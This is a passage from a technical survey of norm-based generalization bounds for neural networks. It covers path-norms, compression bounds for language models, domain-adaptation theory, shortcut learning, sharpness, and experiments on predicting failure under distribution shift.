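Layer normalization is another obstacle for path-norms. It divides the values at each position by a measure of their current spread, so its effect also depends on the input. The batch normalization in ResNets doesn't cause this problem, because one can merge it into the weights after training. Finally, many transformers use smooth activation functions such as GELU, for which the rescaling step in the proof of Theorem 3.1 isn't exact. Gonon and colleagues expect some other parts of the proof to carry over to these functions.

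Theorists have instead used norms of the weight matrices to prove bounds for transformers. In 2022, Edelman and colleagues proved one that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2023) removes the dependence on length. This seems reasonable, since a transformer has the same number of weights however long its input is.

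According to *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026), the earlier bound assumes a limit on a mixed norm of the weights, which combines L2 norms within each matrix, while the length-independent bound assumes a limit on the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. The earlier bound also contains factors for how strongly each layer can pass on changes from the layers before it, so depth can still make it large. The paper tries to reduce the looseness by using each trained matrix's spectrum to choose a suitable measure of its size.

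*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) bounds the excess risk, how much worse the trained model does than the best model in its class. With n training examples, the bounds shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n, so ten times as much data reduces them to a tenth. The basic results assume that certain quantities inside the model are bounded, and extensions allow occasional extreme values. A low excess risk is a different guarantee from a small generalization gap, and a model with low excess risk can still be inaccurate if even the best model in its class is poor.

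### Measuring from the starting point

For networks with one hidden layer, a modified path-norm already gives much better bounds. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measure how far the hidden neurons' incoming weights have moved during training. Their path-norm is

the sum over all hidden neurons j and outputs k of |v_kj| · ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖₂,

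where w_j is the list of incoming weights of neuron j after training, w_j⁰ is the same list before training, and v_kj is the weight from neuron j to output k.

Suppose a neuron starts with incoming weights (3, 4), ends with (3.1, 4), and has one outgoing weight of 2. Its trained incoming weights have an L2 norm of about 5.06, so it contributes about 10.1 to the ordinary path-norm. The new path-norm instead uses the distance the incoming weights moved, which is only 0.1, so the neuron contributes 0.2. In wide networks most neurons' weights move very little, so the difference between the two path-norms can be large.

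The bound grows only logarithmically with width, whereas earlier bounds of this type grew with its square root. It covers smooth activation functions as well as ReLU. Lei and Xie report values below 1, and therefore non-vacuous, for networks with far more weights than training examples. They also prove that their estimate of the class's complexity is within a constant factor of the best possible.

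The improved bound is no longer invariant to rescaling. If we multiply the trained neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the function stays the same, but the neuron's contribution rises from 0.2 to about 9.1 because the rescaled weights are far from the starting point. The bound also has a separate term for the starting network, which remains even when the weights barely move. Extending the approach to deep networks could bring back the problem that Nagarajan and Kolter found, where the distance from the starting point grew with the size of the training set.

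### Using low rank and sparsity

Deep networks often learn weight matrices that are close to low rank, meaning they stretch their input noticeably in only a few directions. Ledent and colleagues use this with the Schatten p quasi-norm, which raises each stretching factor to the power p and adds up the results. As p approaches zero, this sum approaches the number of nonzero factors, which is the rank. Larger values of p give more weight to the size of the factors. One can choose p separately for each layer after training to find the best compromise between rank and size.

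Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed at small p is proportional to width × rank × depth². For a network with width 1,000, rank 10 and depth 20, this comes to 4 million. A bound that counts all the weights would need about 400 million. The spectral norms also matter less at small p, because the required number of examples scales with their product raised to the power 2p/(p + 2). A product of a million multiplies the requirement by a million at p = 2 but by less than 4 at p = 0.1.

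In *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Hieu and Ledent (2026) do the same for sparse networks, in which many individual weights are zero or nearly zero. In their proof, they split each matrix into a few large weights, which they count, and many small ones, whose size they limit with a norm. When the small weights are exactly zero, the bound on the gap is proportional to √(depth × number of nonzero weights / n), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

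If we ignore the constants too, an 18-layer network trained on 1.27 million examples would need fewer than about 70,000 nonzero weights to bring this below 1. More than 99% of ResNet-18's weights would have to be zero. This is demanding, but far less so than reducing its path-norm by a factor of 10^29. In experiments, Hieu and Ledent's bounds also grew more slowly with network size than earlier ones. Both approaches improve on norm-based bounds partly by being closer to a count of weights, so they rely less on the idea that a norm alone can explain generalization.

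### Compression bounds for language models

The bounds that are non-vacuous for large language models go further in this direction and count bits. Suppose someone fixes a code for describing networks before seeing the data. At most 2^k networks have descriptions that are k bits long, so one can bound the gap for all of them at once. With 95% confidence, the gap in error is at most

√( (k ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n) ).

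For a network that compresses to 100,000 bits and a training set of a million independent examples, the bound on the gap between training and test error is about 19 percentage points. The number of weights doesn't matter if the compressed description is short. But the guarantee applies to the compressed network, which may be less accurate than the original.

Zhang and Louis examined compression bounds that Lotfi and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2022. On CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, the compressed networks had a large training error, which grew with the size of the training set and stayed close to their test error. The bound's complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data or between the two datasets. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bounds are tight mainly because of the compressed network's training error, and that they do little to explain why the original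 network generalizes. The bounds are still valid guarantees for the compressed networks.

In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. They bounded the cross-entropy loss for the next token (a word or part of a word), and mixed a small uniform probability into the model's predictions because the loss could otherwise be infinite. The bounds apply to the distribution of documents in the training corpus, and the theorem treats each document as an independent draw.

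A 2024 paper by many of the same researchers used tokens instead of documents as the data points. A corpus has many more tokens than documents, so the models needed much less compression, and the paper obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. Because tokens in a document depend on one another, these bounds apply only to the contexts that occur in the training data. They limit the average loss when the next token after each context is drawn afresh from the distribution of tokens that could follow it.

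Finzi and colleagues tightened this type of bound in 2025 by accounting for the variance of the loss. They studied models trained with the most efficient balance between size and data, which keeps the number of weights per token about constant as models grow. The variance of the loss and the error from compression both fall with size, so the bound on the gap falls too. The path-norms of ResNets, by contrast, grow so fast with depth that they overflow.

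These token-level bounds cover only the average next-token loss after contexts from the training corpus, not contexts from a different source or the text that a model produces in conversation after further training. That average can also be low when the model's predictions are very bad in a small share of contexts.

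## What can a norm say in theory about a changed distribution?

A small path-norm limits the harm a shift can do if the shift moves each input only slightly and leaves its label unchanged. This is because the path-norm limits how steeply the network's output can change with its input (a Lipschitz bound). Theorem 3.1 assumes a single distribution, and the Lipschitz bound can supply the extra term needed when the distribution changes.

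### Pairing training inputs with shifted ones

Suppose we can pair each input from the training distribution with an input from the changed distribution that has the same label. A photograph might go with a slightly noisier version of itself, for example. The distance within a pair is the largest difference in any coordinate. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The network's outputs on the two inputs differ by at most the path-norm times the distance.
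2. The label is the same for both inputs, so the two losses differ by at most L times that amount, where L is the loss constant from Theorem 3.1.
3. Averaging over all the pairs gives

change in expected loss ≤ L × path-norm × average distance.

This holds for every pairing that preserves labels, so we can use the one with the smallest average distance.

For cross-entropy, L = √2. If the path-norm is 10 and the average distance is 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, the expected loss changes by at most √2 × 10 × 8/255, or about 0.44. However, the distance has to be in the units the network receives. Software for ImageNet usually divides pixel values by about 0.22, which turns 8/255 into about 0.14 and raises the bound to about 2.

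The shifted gap also includes the ordinary generalization gap, which the slightly sharper version of Theorem 3.1 limits to about 0.85 for a ResNet-18 with a path-norm of 10. More training data would reduce the 0.85 but not the 2. Halving the path-norm would halve both. This is probably the best theoretical reason to hope that a measure designed for one distribution could help with another.

With the path-norm of 1.3 × 10^30 that Gonon and colleagues measured for a real ResNet-18, the bound rises from 0.44 to about 6 × 10^28. It would be below 1 only if the average distance were less than about 5 × 10^(−31), but the smallest possible change to a pixel in an image file is 1/255. Large shifts make the bound useless even at a path-norm of 10. For example, repainting a photograph will probably change at least one pixel from nearly black to nearly white, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound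 is about 14.

Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, turn a bound of this kind into a practical check on whether replacing a model with one trained on newer data will harm performance on the old data. They consider the exact Lipschitz constant intractable, so they measure how steep the loss is at held-out examples and take a high percentile, such as the 99th. They also measure distances between image features, because distances between raw pixels mean little. On image benchmarks, a score that combined this shift term with the difference between the two models' outputs ranked harmful updates well. But the guarantee holds only if the loss is nowhere steeper than the chosen percentile, and computing the distance requires samples from both distributions.

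The labels in a pair may also differ. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) allows for this by adding the distance between the labels to the bound. A smaller norm reduces the part of the bound that comes from the inputs but does not change the part that comes from the labels.

A norm can also be too small for the network to fit the labels. A network whose weights are all zero has a path-norm of zero, and its loss is the same on every distribution because it gives every class the same probability. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) includes this trade-off in a bound for models trained on one distribution and used on another. Lowering the Lipschitz constant shrinks the bound's distribution-shift term but makes the true labels harder to fit, so the bound may be U-shaped in that constant.

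### The best joint error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the classical bound for domain adaptation, which means training a classifier on one distribution (the source) for use on another (the target). For any classifier in a given class, such as all networks of one architecture,

target error ≤ source error + D + λ.

Two classifiers in the class may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs. D is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

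The proof compares the trained classifier with a reference, the classifier that achieves λ. The trained classifier's target error is at most the reference's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement on source inputs, which is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since the reference's source and target errors sum to λ.

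Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on current users' email and then used for a new user. If the source error is 2%, D is 5 points and λ is 3%, the filter misclassifies at most 10% of the new user's email. If the new user receives the same email as current users, D is zero. But if only the new user considers newsletters spam, and newsletters are a fifth of the email, every filter misclassifies each newsletter for either the new user or the current users, so λ is at least 20%. Nobody could detect this from the filter's weights or the new user's unlabelled email. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) similarly notes that methods that try to bring the two sets of inputs closer together may not help if no classifier does well on both.

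Limiting the path-norm doesn't reduce D by itself, because scaling down the output neurons' weights and biases shrinks the path-norm without changing any classification. Shen and colleagues (2018) gave a later version of the bound that uses the size of the outputs instead. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) restates it with a distance term that depends on the Lipschitz constant and the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that any pairing of source and target inputs can achieve. The bound still includes the best joint error, because this pairing ignores labels.

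| Term | What it takes to estimate it | Effect of a smaller norm |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | Labelled examples from the training distribution | Limits how far it can exceed the training error |
| Lipschitz constant and distance | Unlabelled inputs from deployment | Limits the Lipschitz constant but not the distance |
| Best joint error λ | Labelled examples from deployment, or an assumption | Cannot lower λ, and a stricter limit on the class may raise it |

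Developers who have neither kind of deployment data must assume something about the shift. Yu and colleagues consider such assumptions unavoidable in any case, because no model can generalize to inputs that are nothing like its training data.

### A shortcut with a smaller path-norm

These bounds are upper limits, so they don't imply that the network with the smaller norm will do better after a shift. The opposite can happen. Suppose each example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its label is the sign of x₁. Throughout training, x₂ = 3x₁. A network could use the intended rule, which reads x₁, or a shortcut, which reads x₂:

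- Intended rule: f(x) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) = x₁
- Shortcut: g(x) = ReLU(x₂/3) − ReLU(−x₂/3) = x₂/3

The path-norm is 1 + 1 = 2 for f and 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 for g. The two networks give identical outputs on every training example, so their margins are identical, and g still has the lower value after dividing the path-norm by the margin. If x₂ = −3x₁ at deployment, f is still always right, but g, the network with the lower norm, outputs −x₁ and is always wrong.

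The pairing bound holds in this example, but it ranks the networks in the wrong order. If x₁ is either 1 or −1, pairs with matching labels, such as (1, 3) and (1, −3), are 6 apart. The path-norm therefore limits the change in output to 12 for f and 4 for g, while the actual changes are 0 and 2. The exact Lipschitz constants, 1 and 1/3, give limits of 6 and 2, so a tighter measure of steepness doesn't correct the order.

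The example also shows why the labels within a pair have to match. If we ignored them, we could pair (1, 3) with (−1, 3), which is only 2 away. Anjidani and colleagues use this kind of unlabelled distance, assuming that the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. That assumption holds here, but their limit fails. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which changes by at most 1 per unit of output, the limit for g would be 1/3 × 2, or about 0.67, but its loss rises by 1, from 0.31 to 1.31. For the unlabelled distance to be safe, the labels would also have to change only gradually as the inputs change.

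The shortcut has the lower norm only because x₂ is on a larger scale. If x₂ = x₁ in training, both path-norms are 2. The path-norm treats all inputs alike, so it can't distinguish the two networks. If x₂ = x₁/3, the intended rule has the lower norm. Which network has the lower norm therefore depends on the units of the inputs, not on which input the developers wanted the network to use.

A model may rely on a shortcut even when its training data include some examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as real data might. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always matched the label. Another, the shortcut, matched it only 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and the rest were noise. The model got every training example right,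 but fewer than 40% of examples in a test set where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

They also proved a theorem about the linear model with the smallest L2 norm among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. In a linear model every weight is a path, so the L2 norm is also the L2 path-norm. If the shortcut is large enough, there are enough noise inputs, and the shortcut rarely fails, this model relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect input. It can handle most examples with a small weight on the shortcut and use the noise inputs to memorize the others. If there are more training examples than inputs, a classifier that gives every training example the same margin must ignore both the shortcut and the noise, but it needs a larger norm to reach a margin of 1.

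A shortcut feature can lower the norm a classifier needs even if its values aren't larger than those of other features. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. In their image experiments, separating more examples without the shortcut took a larger norm. A classifier can therefore keep its norm lower by using the background for typical pictures and the animal's shape for the few exceptions. A background weight of 1 would be enough to classify the typical pictures by background alone. If fitting the exceptions by shape takes only 1% of the norm needed to fit everything by shape, their theorem puts that weight at 0.8 or more. If the exceptions take as much norm as the whole dataset, the weight has to be zero. So whether a preference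 for low norms favours shortcuts depends on the data.

### When the simplest rule is the right one

These examples may be contrived, and simple functions may usually extrapolate better than complicated ones. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, develop a theory of this kind, assuming that the true model is the simplest one that fits the source data. They prove that fitting the source data with a penalty on complexity then finds the true model, and that the fitted model's excess loss on the target shrinks roughly like 1/n when the true model is simpler than every alternative by a fixed amount. Their assumption is false in the shortcut example if simplicity means a low path-norm.

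They support the assumption with a small experiment. A network trained to reproduce its three inputs near four corners of a cube also reproduced them near the other four. They also trained comparison networks to fit the same data but give different outputs near the other four corners, and these networks had larger squared weights. This is weak evidence about shortcuts, because the comparison networks had to fit deliberately altered outputs, which would be expected to require larger weights, whereas training finds a shortcut unprompted because the shortcut needs only small weights.

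Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that the word "simplicity" can hide this sort of assumption. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class of models to good generalization, but no theorem does the same for a property of a single model, such as a low norm. Their argument concerns ordinary generalization. The problem is worse after a shift, because even the theorems about classes assume that training and test data come from the same distribution.

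*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a more precise condition for rules that must work on longer inputs than those seen in training. Choosing the least complex function that fits the data finds the correct function once the data rule out every other function of equal or lower complexity. In the shortcut example, the training data never rule out the shortcut.

A preference for simple functions also fails when the intended rule depends on something that never varied in training. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) proves that several simple kinds of network learn the lowest-degree function that fits their data, where the degree is roughly the number of inputs multiplied together. Suppose all inputs are 1 or −1 and the true function is x₁x₂, but x₂ is always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit is x₁, which is wrong whenever x₂ is −1. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension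 Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-degree fit always fails in this way if the true function uses inputs that were fixed during training. A rule with an exception that never came up in training has the same structure.

The reply therefore works only if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the training data, by the measure of simplicity in use. This is plausible for camera noise, where nearly identical images should get identical labels. It is much less plausible when the rule has rare exceptions, or when some prominent feature of the training data happens to correlate with the label.

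### A bound based on sharpness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, take a different approach. They divide the space of examples into K cells, such that the loss on a training example differs by at most ε from the loss on any other example in its cell. With probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ training loss + M·d + 2ε + 3M·√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ))/n).

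M is the largest possible loss, and the training and target samples each contain n examples. The distance d is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between the cell's share of training examples and its share of target examples. A shift that only moves examples within their cells leaves d close to zero, so it has little effect if the loss varies little within each cell.

Unlike many older bounds, this one doesn't grow with network size, but it needs a lot of data to be informative. In an experiment with a spurious feature, Zou and colleagues used 500 training examples and set K to 1,000. With those values, the last term of the theorem at 95% confidence is about five times the largest possible loss. Computing d also requires examples from the target distribution.

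Because ε is hard to compute, Zou and colleagues use sharpness as a substitute. They define sharpness as the sum of the squared trained weights multiplied by the total curvature of the training loss, and prove that low sharpness implies a low upper limit on ε. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so only the outgoing weights are trained. It also assumes that the curvature of the loss changes gradually within each cell, and that the cell's worst training example lies near a point where the loss is lowest. Even under these assumptions, the result holds only with some probability over the random weights. The theorem's formula gives a probability of about 21% for inputs with 100 coordinates whose squares average 1.

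Their experiments go beyond these assumptions. They trained four-layer networks on handwritten digits at five of six rotation angles and tested them on the sixth. Flatter networks were generally more accurate. They report the same tendency for 18 networks tested on detecting tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, and for 60 networks per test style tested on recognizing objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches. They plot digit results for test angles between 15° and 60°, each between two training angles, so this shift was fairly mild.

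In another experiment, they fitted a linear model to 50 examples with a penalty on its squared weights, then gradually rotated the true rule away from the one in training. Models with a larger penalty had lower sharpness, and their test loss rose less. But a larger penalty also pulls the outputs towards zero, which reduces the error when the true rule is close to the reverse of the learned one. A model that had learned nothing and always output zero would do even better then.

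The wrong network also scores better on sharpness in the shortcut example. In a linear model that receives both inputs, the intended rule has weights (1, 0) and the shortcut has weights (0, 1/3). For squared error, the curvature depends only on the training inputs, so it is the same for both, but the squared weights sum to 1 for the intended rule and 1/9 for the shortcut. The shortcut is therefore nine times flatter when curvature is scaled by the squared weights. The original quantity, ε, could separate the two models if one cell contained both (1, 3) and (1, −3), because the shortcut's loss varies widely within that cell while the intended rule's does not. But measuring that variation requires running the models on (1, −3), an input that never occurs in training.

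## Have norms predicted failure on shifted data in experiments?

Norms have mostly not predicted failure on shifted data in experiments, although the path-norm itself has barely had a fair test. Nakai and colleagues trained almost 13,000 image classifiers and checked whether measures computed beforehand could predict how badly each network would do on noisy images. Norms of the weights did about as well as guessing, or worse. Measures of how strongly a network reacts to small changes did better. However, the benchmark's "path-norm" is a different quantity from the one in the theorems. In other experiments on shifted data, the most successful measures aren't norms of the weights.

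### Ranking networks on noisy images

A norm should predict failure well when the shift is random noise, which moves each input only slightly and doesn't change its label. A small path-norm provably limits the harm from such shifts.

Nakai and colleagues trained three convolutional architectures on ordinary CIFAR-10 images: a simple three-layer network, a 32-layer ResNet, and Network-in-Network, which the earlier ranking studies also used. Within each architecture they varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed. For Network-in-Network they also varied depth and width. They then tested the networks on two altered versions of the test images. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted images, and CIFAR-10-P contains sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. Both include many kinds of alteration, but the study seems to rely mostly on Gaussian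 noise, which changes every pixel by a small random amount.

The table gives Ψ, the average rank correlation between each measure and the clean gap, and between each measure and the shifted gap on each altered version. Each average is over groups of networks that differ in only one setting. The last column comes from a separate test that used each measure to pick one network, and lower numbers in that column are better.

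| Measure | Data it needs | Ψ, clean | Ψ, corrupted | Ψ, perturbed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Path-norm" (sum of log layer norms) | None | 0.138 | −0.017 | −0.058 | 0.435 |
| Distance from starting weights | None | −0.130 | 0.001 | −0.056 | 0.753 |
| Sharpness | Training data | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.292 | 0.144 |
| Distance-weighted sharpness | Training data | 0.153 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 0.132 |
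| Input gradient | Training data | −0.032 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| Training loss | Training data | −0.096 | 0.077 | 0.131 | 0.195 |
| Accuracy on held-back clean images | Held-back labelled images | – | – | – | 0.178 |
| Random choice | None | – | – | – | 0.394 |

Sharpness here is how much the training loss rises after the weights are moved one small step in a harmful direction. The distance-weighted version adds random noise to the weights instead and multiplies the largest resulting rise in loss by how far the weights have moved since training began.

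The "path-norm" ranked about 57% of pairs correctly by their gaps on clean data, but only 49% on corrupted images and 47% on perturbed ones, which is no better than chance. The two kinds of sharpness ranked about 60% of pairs correctly on corrupted images and 65% on perturbed ones. They did better than on clean data, but still got more than a third of the pairs wrong.

The benchmark replaced the path-norm used in the theorems with a sum of log layer norms, which is not rescaling-invariant. Its result therefore doesn't show how well the path-norm itself would have done, which might have been better or worse on the same networks.

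The results also differed widely between architectures, which the averages don't show. For Network-in-Network, the Ψ of the "path-norm" fell from 0.189 on clean data to −0.125 on corrupted images. For the simple network, it was slightly negative on both. It stayed positive only for the ResNet, where it fell from 0.302 to 0.083, and even that result may rest on very little data. One of the ten norm and margin measures had only 43 usable groups of ResNets, while each of the others had 582. That measure was probably the "path-norm", since its score for weight decay is exactly 1 on every target.

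Weight decay provides the clearest example of how a norm that is informative on clean data can be misleading on shifted data. When two Network-in-Network models differed only in weight decay, the one with the larger "path-norm" had the larger clean gap about 63% of the time, but the larger gap on corrupted images only 25% of the time. Because weight decay shrinks the weights, it seems to have narrowed the clean gap in these networks while widening the shifted one.

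Nakai and colleagues also looked at sign errors, the share of comparisons that a measure gets backwards, separately for each setting that changed. For Network-in-Network on corrupted images, many measures were close to chance or worse when only the learning rate changed. When weight decay changed, a broad set of measures, including some based on sharpness, had lower sign errors. So a measure with a decent average Ψ may not help with the particular choice a developer is making.

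### Steepness where the data are

The input gradient is the benchmark measure closest to what the path-norm is supposed to control. It measures how much the loss changes when a training image changes slightly. Cancelling and inactive paths can inflate the path-norm but not the input gradient, because the input gradient reflects the actual steepness at the training images. However, it gives no guarantee about other inputs.

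The input gradient had almost no relationship with the gap on clean data, but on noisy images it ranked 59% and 61% of pairs correctly. This roughly fits the argument that pairs each training input with a shifted one, because steepness should matter more once the inputs move. The theory behind the path-norm may therefore be right to focus on steepness, but the norms of the weights may be too crude to measure it.

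The input gradient also shrinks when a network becomes very confident about its training images, because the loss is then close to zero and can hardly change. Training loss alone had a Ψ of 0.077 on corrupted images and 0.131 on perturbed ones, so some of the input gradient's success may come from how well each network fitted its training data.

### Separating out the damage from the shift

The shifted gap includes the ordinary generalization gap, so a measure could score well by predicting only that part. Nakai and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking test with a stricter target, accuracy on clean test images minus accuracy on altered ones.

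Most scores fell. The Ψ of distance-weighted sharpness dropped from 0.208 to 0.090 on corrupted images and from 0.292 to 0.127 on perturbed ones. The input gradient scored higher, at 0.150 and 0.221. The "path-norm" still had the wrong sign, at −0.048 and −0.086.

The results reversed for the ResNets. Across all the ResNets on corrupted images, ordinary sharpness had a τ of −0.334 with the stricter target, so it ranked only a third of pairs correctly. The best measure was distance from the starting weights, with a τ of 0.592, although it had been the worst predictor of the clean gap, at −0.583. ResNets whose weights had moved further tended to have smaller gaps on clean data but lost more accuracy to noise.

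That reversal may not mean much, since a network that does well on clean images has more accuracy to lose. For example, a classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy when the images get noisier. The same objection applies to every result that uses a difference between two accuracies, including the more favourable ones.

### Picking one network

A developer usually wants to choose one network, not rank a collection. To test how well each measure guides that choice, Nakai and colleagues sorted the networks into 26 sets, each with one architecture, one batch of experiments and one type of altered image. They kept only the 9,682 networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less. They then used each measure to pick one network per set, usually the one with the lowest value. The regret is the chosen network's shifted gap minus the smallest shifted gap in the set, divided by the difference between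 the largest and smallest.

Suppose the gaps in a set run from 20 to 40 points. Choosing by distance-weighted sharpness, whose average regret was 0.132, would then give a network with a gap of 22.6 points. Choosing by accuracy on held-back clean images would give 23.6, choosing at random 27.9, and choosing by the "path-norm" 28.7. The "path-norm" was available for only 22 of the 26 sets, so its comparison with the others isn't quite fair. Choosing the network whose weights had moved least would give 35.1 points, not far from the worst available.

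The advantage of sharpness over clean accuracy is small and uncertain. The 95% interval for regret is 0.084 to 0.188 for sharpness and 0.111 to 0.255 for clean accuracy, so the two overlap a good deal. Nakai and colleagues also warn that many sets share networks or training settings, which their intervals ignore. Clean accuracy takes little effort to measure and most developers already measure it, so a new measure has to beat it by a clear margin to be worth using.

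Without the limit on training loss, the "path-norm" improves from 0.435 to 0.153, far better than random choice (0.478) and better than clean accuracy (0.300). The limit had excluded about 3,300 networks that fitted their training data less well, and the test rewards a small gap between accuracy with and without noise. A network that has learned nothing gets about 10% of CIFAR-10 right either way, so its gap is zero. If its weights have also collapsed towards zero, its norm will be very small, and selecting by "path-norm" will pick it. The improvement may therefore come from picking failed networks.

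The strength of the noise matters too. On corrupted images, the regret of clean accuracy rose from 0.129 at the weakest of five levels to 0.365 at the strongest, while that of ordinary sharpness stayed between 0.049 and 0.138. None of the five best measures at the weakest level were among the five best at the next. The "path-norm" was worse than random choice at all five levels. Each level had only 4 to 10 sets of networks, so these results are rough.

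Choosing a measure by its record on a closely related shift brought no visible benefit over choosing one by its record on clean data. Nakai and colleagues chose the best measure on corrupted images and applied it to perturbed ones. Its regret was 0.196, compared with 0.159 for a measure chosen on clean data. When they chose on perturbed images and applied the measure to corrupted ones, the figures were 0.274 and 0.207. Both approaches beat random choice.

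Nakai and colleagues are careful not to overstate their results. The target is a small gap, which a model can have without high accuracy on the altered images. They did not fix the limit on training loss in advance. They tested three fairly small convolutional architectures on small images with artificial damage, so the results are not evidence about natural shifts, larger datasets or transformers.

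### Changes of style and source

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, studied shifts beyond noise. They trained about 12,000 networks, with between 386,000 and 25 million weights each, on three collections of images: handwritten digits at different rotations, pictures in different styles, and photographs from different sources. Each time, they used some of the rotations, styles or sources for training and another for testing. For every combination, they tried 100 random choices of settings such as learning rate and weight decay.

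They mainly aimed to test the domain adaptation theory of Ben-David and colleagues. They estimated the theory's measure of distance between the source and target distributions by training a classifier on the network's internal features to tell source images from target images. They used half of the target images, without labels, for calculations like this one, and the other half to measure the error.

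The theory was a poor guide to which networks would do well. Its assumptions mostly held, including a low best joint error, but the distance term was misleading. Networks often did well on the target even though their features made the two distributions easy to tell apart. This could happen if a network put upright and tilted threes in separate clusters, which would make the distance large, but kept both clusters on the correct side of every boundary between digits.

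Several measures without such a theory did better, including the entropy of the predictions (how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes), a measure based on Fisher information (how sensitive the predictions are to the weights), and the norm of the Jacobian (how steep the outputs are at particular inputs). None of these three is a norm of the weights. Like the input gradient's success on noisy images, the Jacobian's success suggests that steepness is informative when researchers measure it directly.

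The evidence on sharpness is less consistent. Zou and colleagues found that flatter networks were usually more accurate on rotated digits and new image styles, and mostly on noisy CIFAR-10 images too. But Andriushchenko and colleagues, who compared larger models in 2023, including transformers, found several cases in which sharper networks made fewer errors on shifted data. In their experiments, sharpness correlated mainly with training settings such as the learning rate, and those settings helped in some cases and hurt in others. If that is generally true, sharpness will predict failure only in collections of networks where the settings that raise it also cause failure.

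### Accuracy on familiar data

The simplest alternative to these measures is accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data often have higher accuracy on shifted data too, and the relationship is sometimes nearly linear, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". Vedantam and colleagues saw this kind of relationship, but networks with the same accuracy on familiar images still differed considerably on shifted images.

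Clean accuracy can't help predict which models will fail on shifted data when they all score about the same, like the 100 copies of BERT that differed so much on sentences with subject and object swapped. A measure computed from the weights would be most valuable in this case, but none of the studies above tested one on such a group of models.

In some settings, image classifiers with higher test accuracy do worse on new classes. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and trained a new final layer for each on the classes in CIFAR-100. They then measured accuracy on those new classes, and repeated the experiment with different architectures, optimizers and datasets. In 9 of the 16 set-ups they report, networks with higher test accuracy on the original classes tended to do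 worse on the new ones. The correlation between the two accuracies ranged from −0.96 to 0.76.

### The shape of internal features

Chou and colleagues found a better predictor, the effective dimension of the networks' internal values. When a classifier processes many pictures of dogs, the values in its last hidden layer form a cloud of points, one for each picture. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads out, with more weight on the points that matter for separating the classes. Calculating it requires labelled images from the training distribution and access to the network's internals, but nothing from the new task.

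Higher effective dimension was associated with better results on new classes in all 16 set-ups, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. This is a little surprising, because a low dimension is good for the original task. In the theory Chou and colleagues use, halving the dimension, with everything else fixed, halves the number of neurons needed to tell the familiar classes apart. They interpret the result as a sign that networks with a low dimension have become overspecialized and lost information that their own classes didn't require but other classes might.

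Chou and colleagues then tried the idea on 20 published ImageNet architectures, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. For one small network, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7%, but accuracy on a flower dataset fell from 88.3% to 79.2%, and the effective dimension fell from about 11 to 9. Across nine datasets, they correctly predicted which weights would transfer better 73% of the time using their geometric measures, compared with 37% using ImageNet accuracy.

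The comparison with 37% somewhat overstates the advantage of the geometric measures. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy always picks the newer weights, so a rule that always picked the older ones would have been right about 63% of the time without measuring anything. The geometric measures beat that rule by 10 points, compared with 36 points over ImageNet accuracy.

A more basic limitation is that these experiments test whether features are useful after someone has trained a new final layer on labelled examples. A developer worried that a deployed model will misbehave wants to know how it behaves without further training. A network could have rich features, and so transfer well, even though its existing final layer relies on a shortcut.

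### Unlabelled inputs from deployment

Yu and colleagues describe several ways to predict a network's performance from unlabelled deployment inputs. One measures how far these inputs are from the training data, which has the weakness that Vedantam and colleagues found. Another uses the network's confidence, and a third uses its agreement with other networks.

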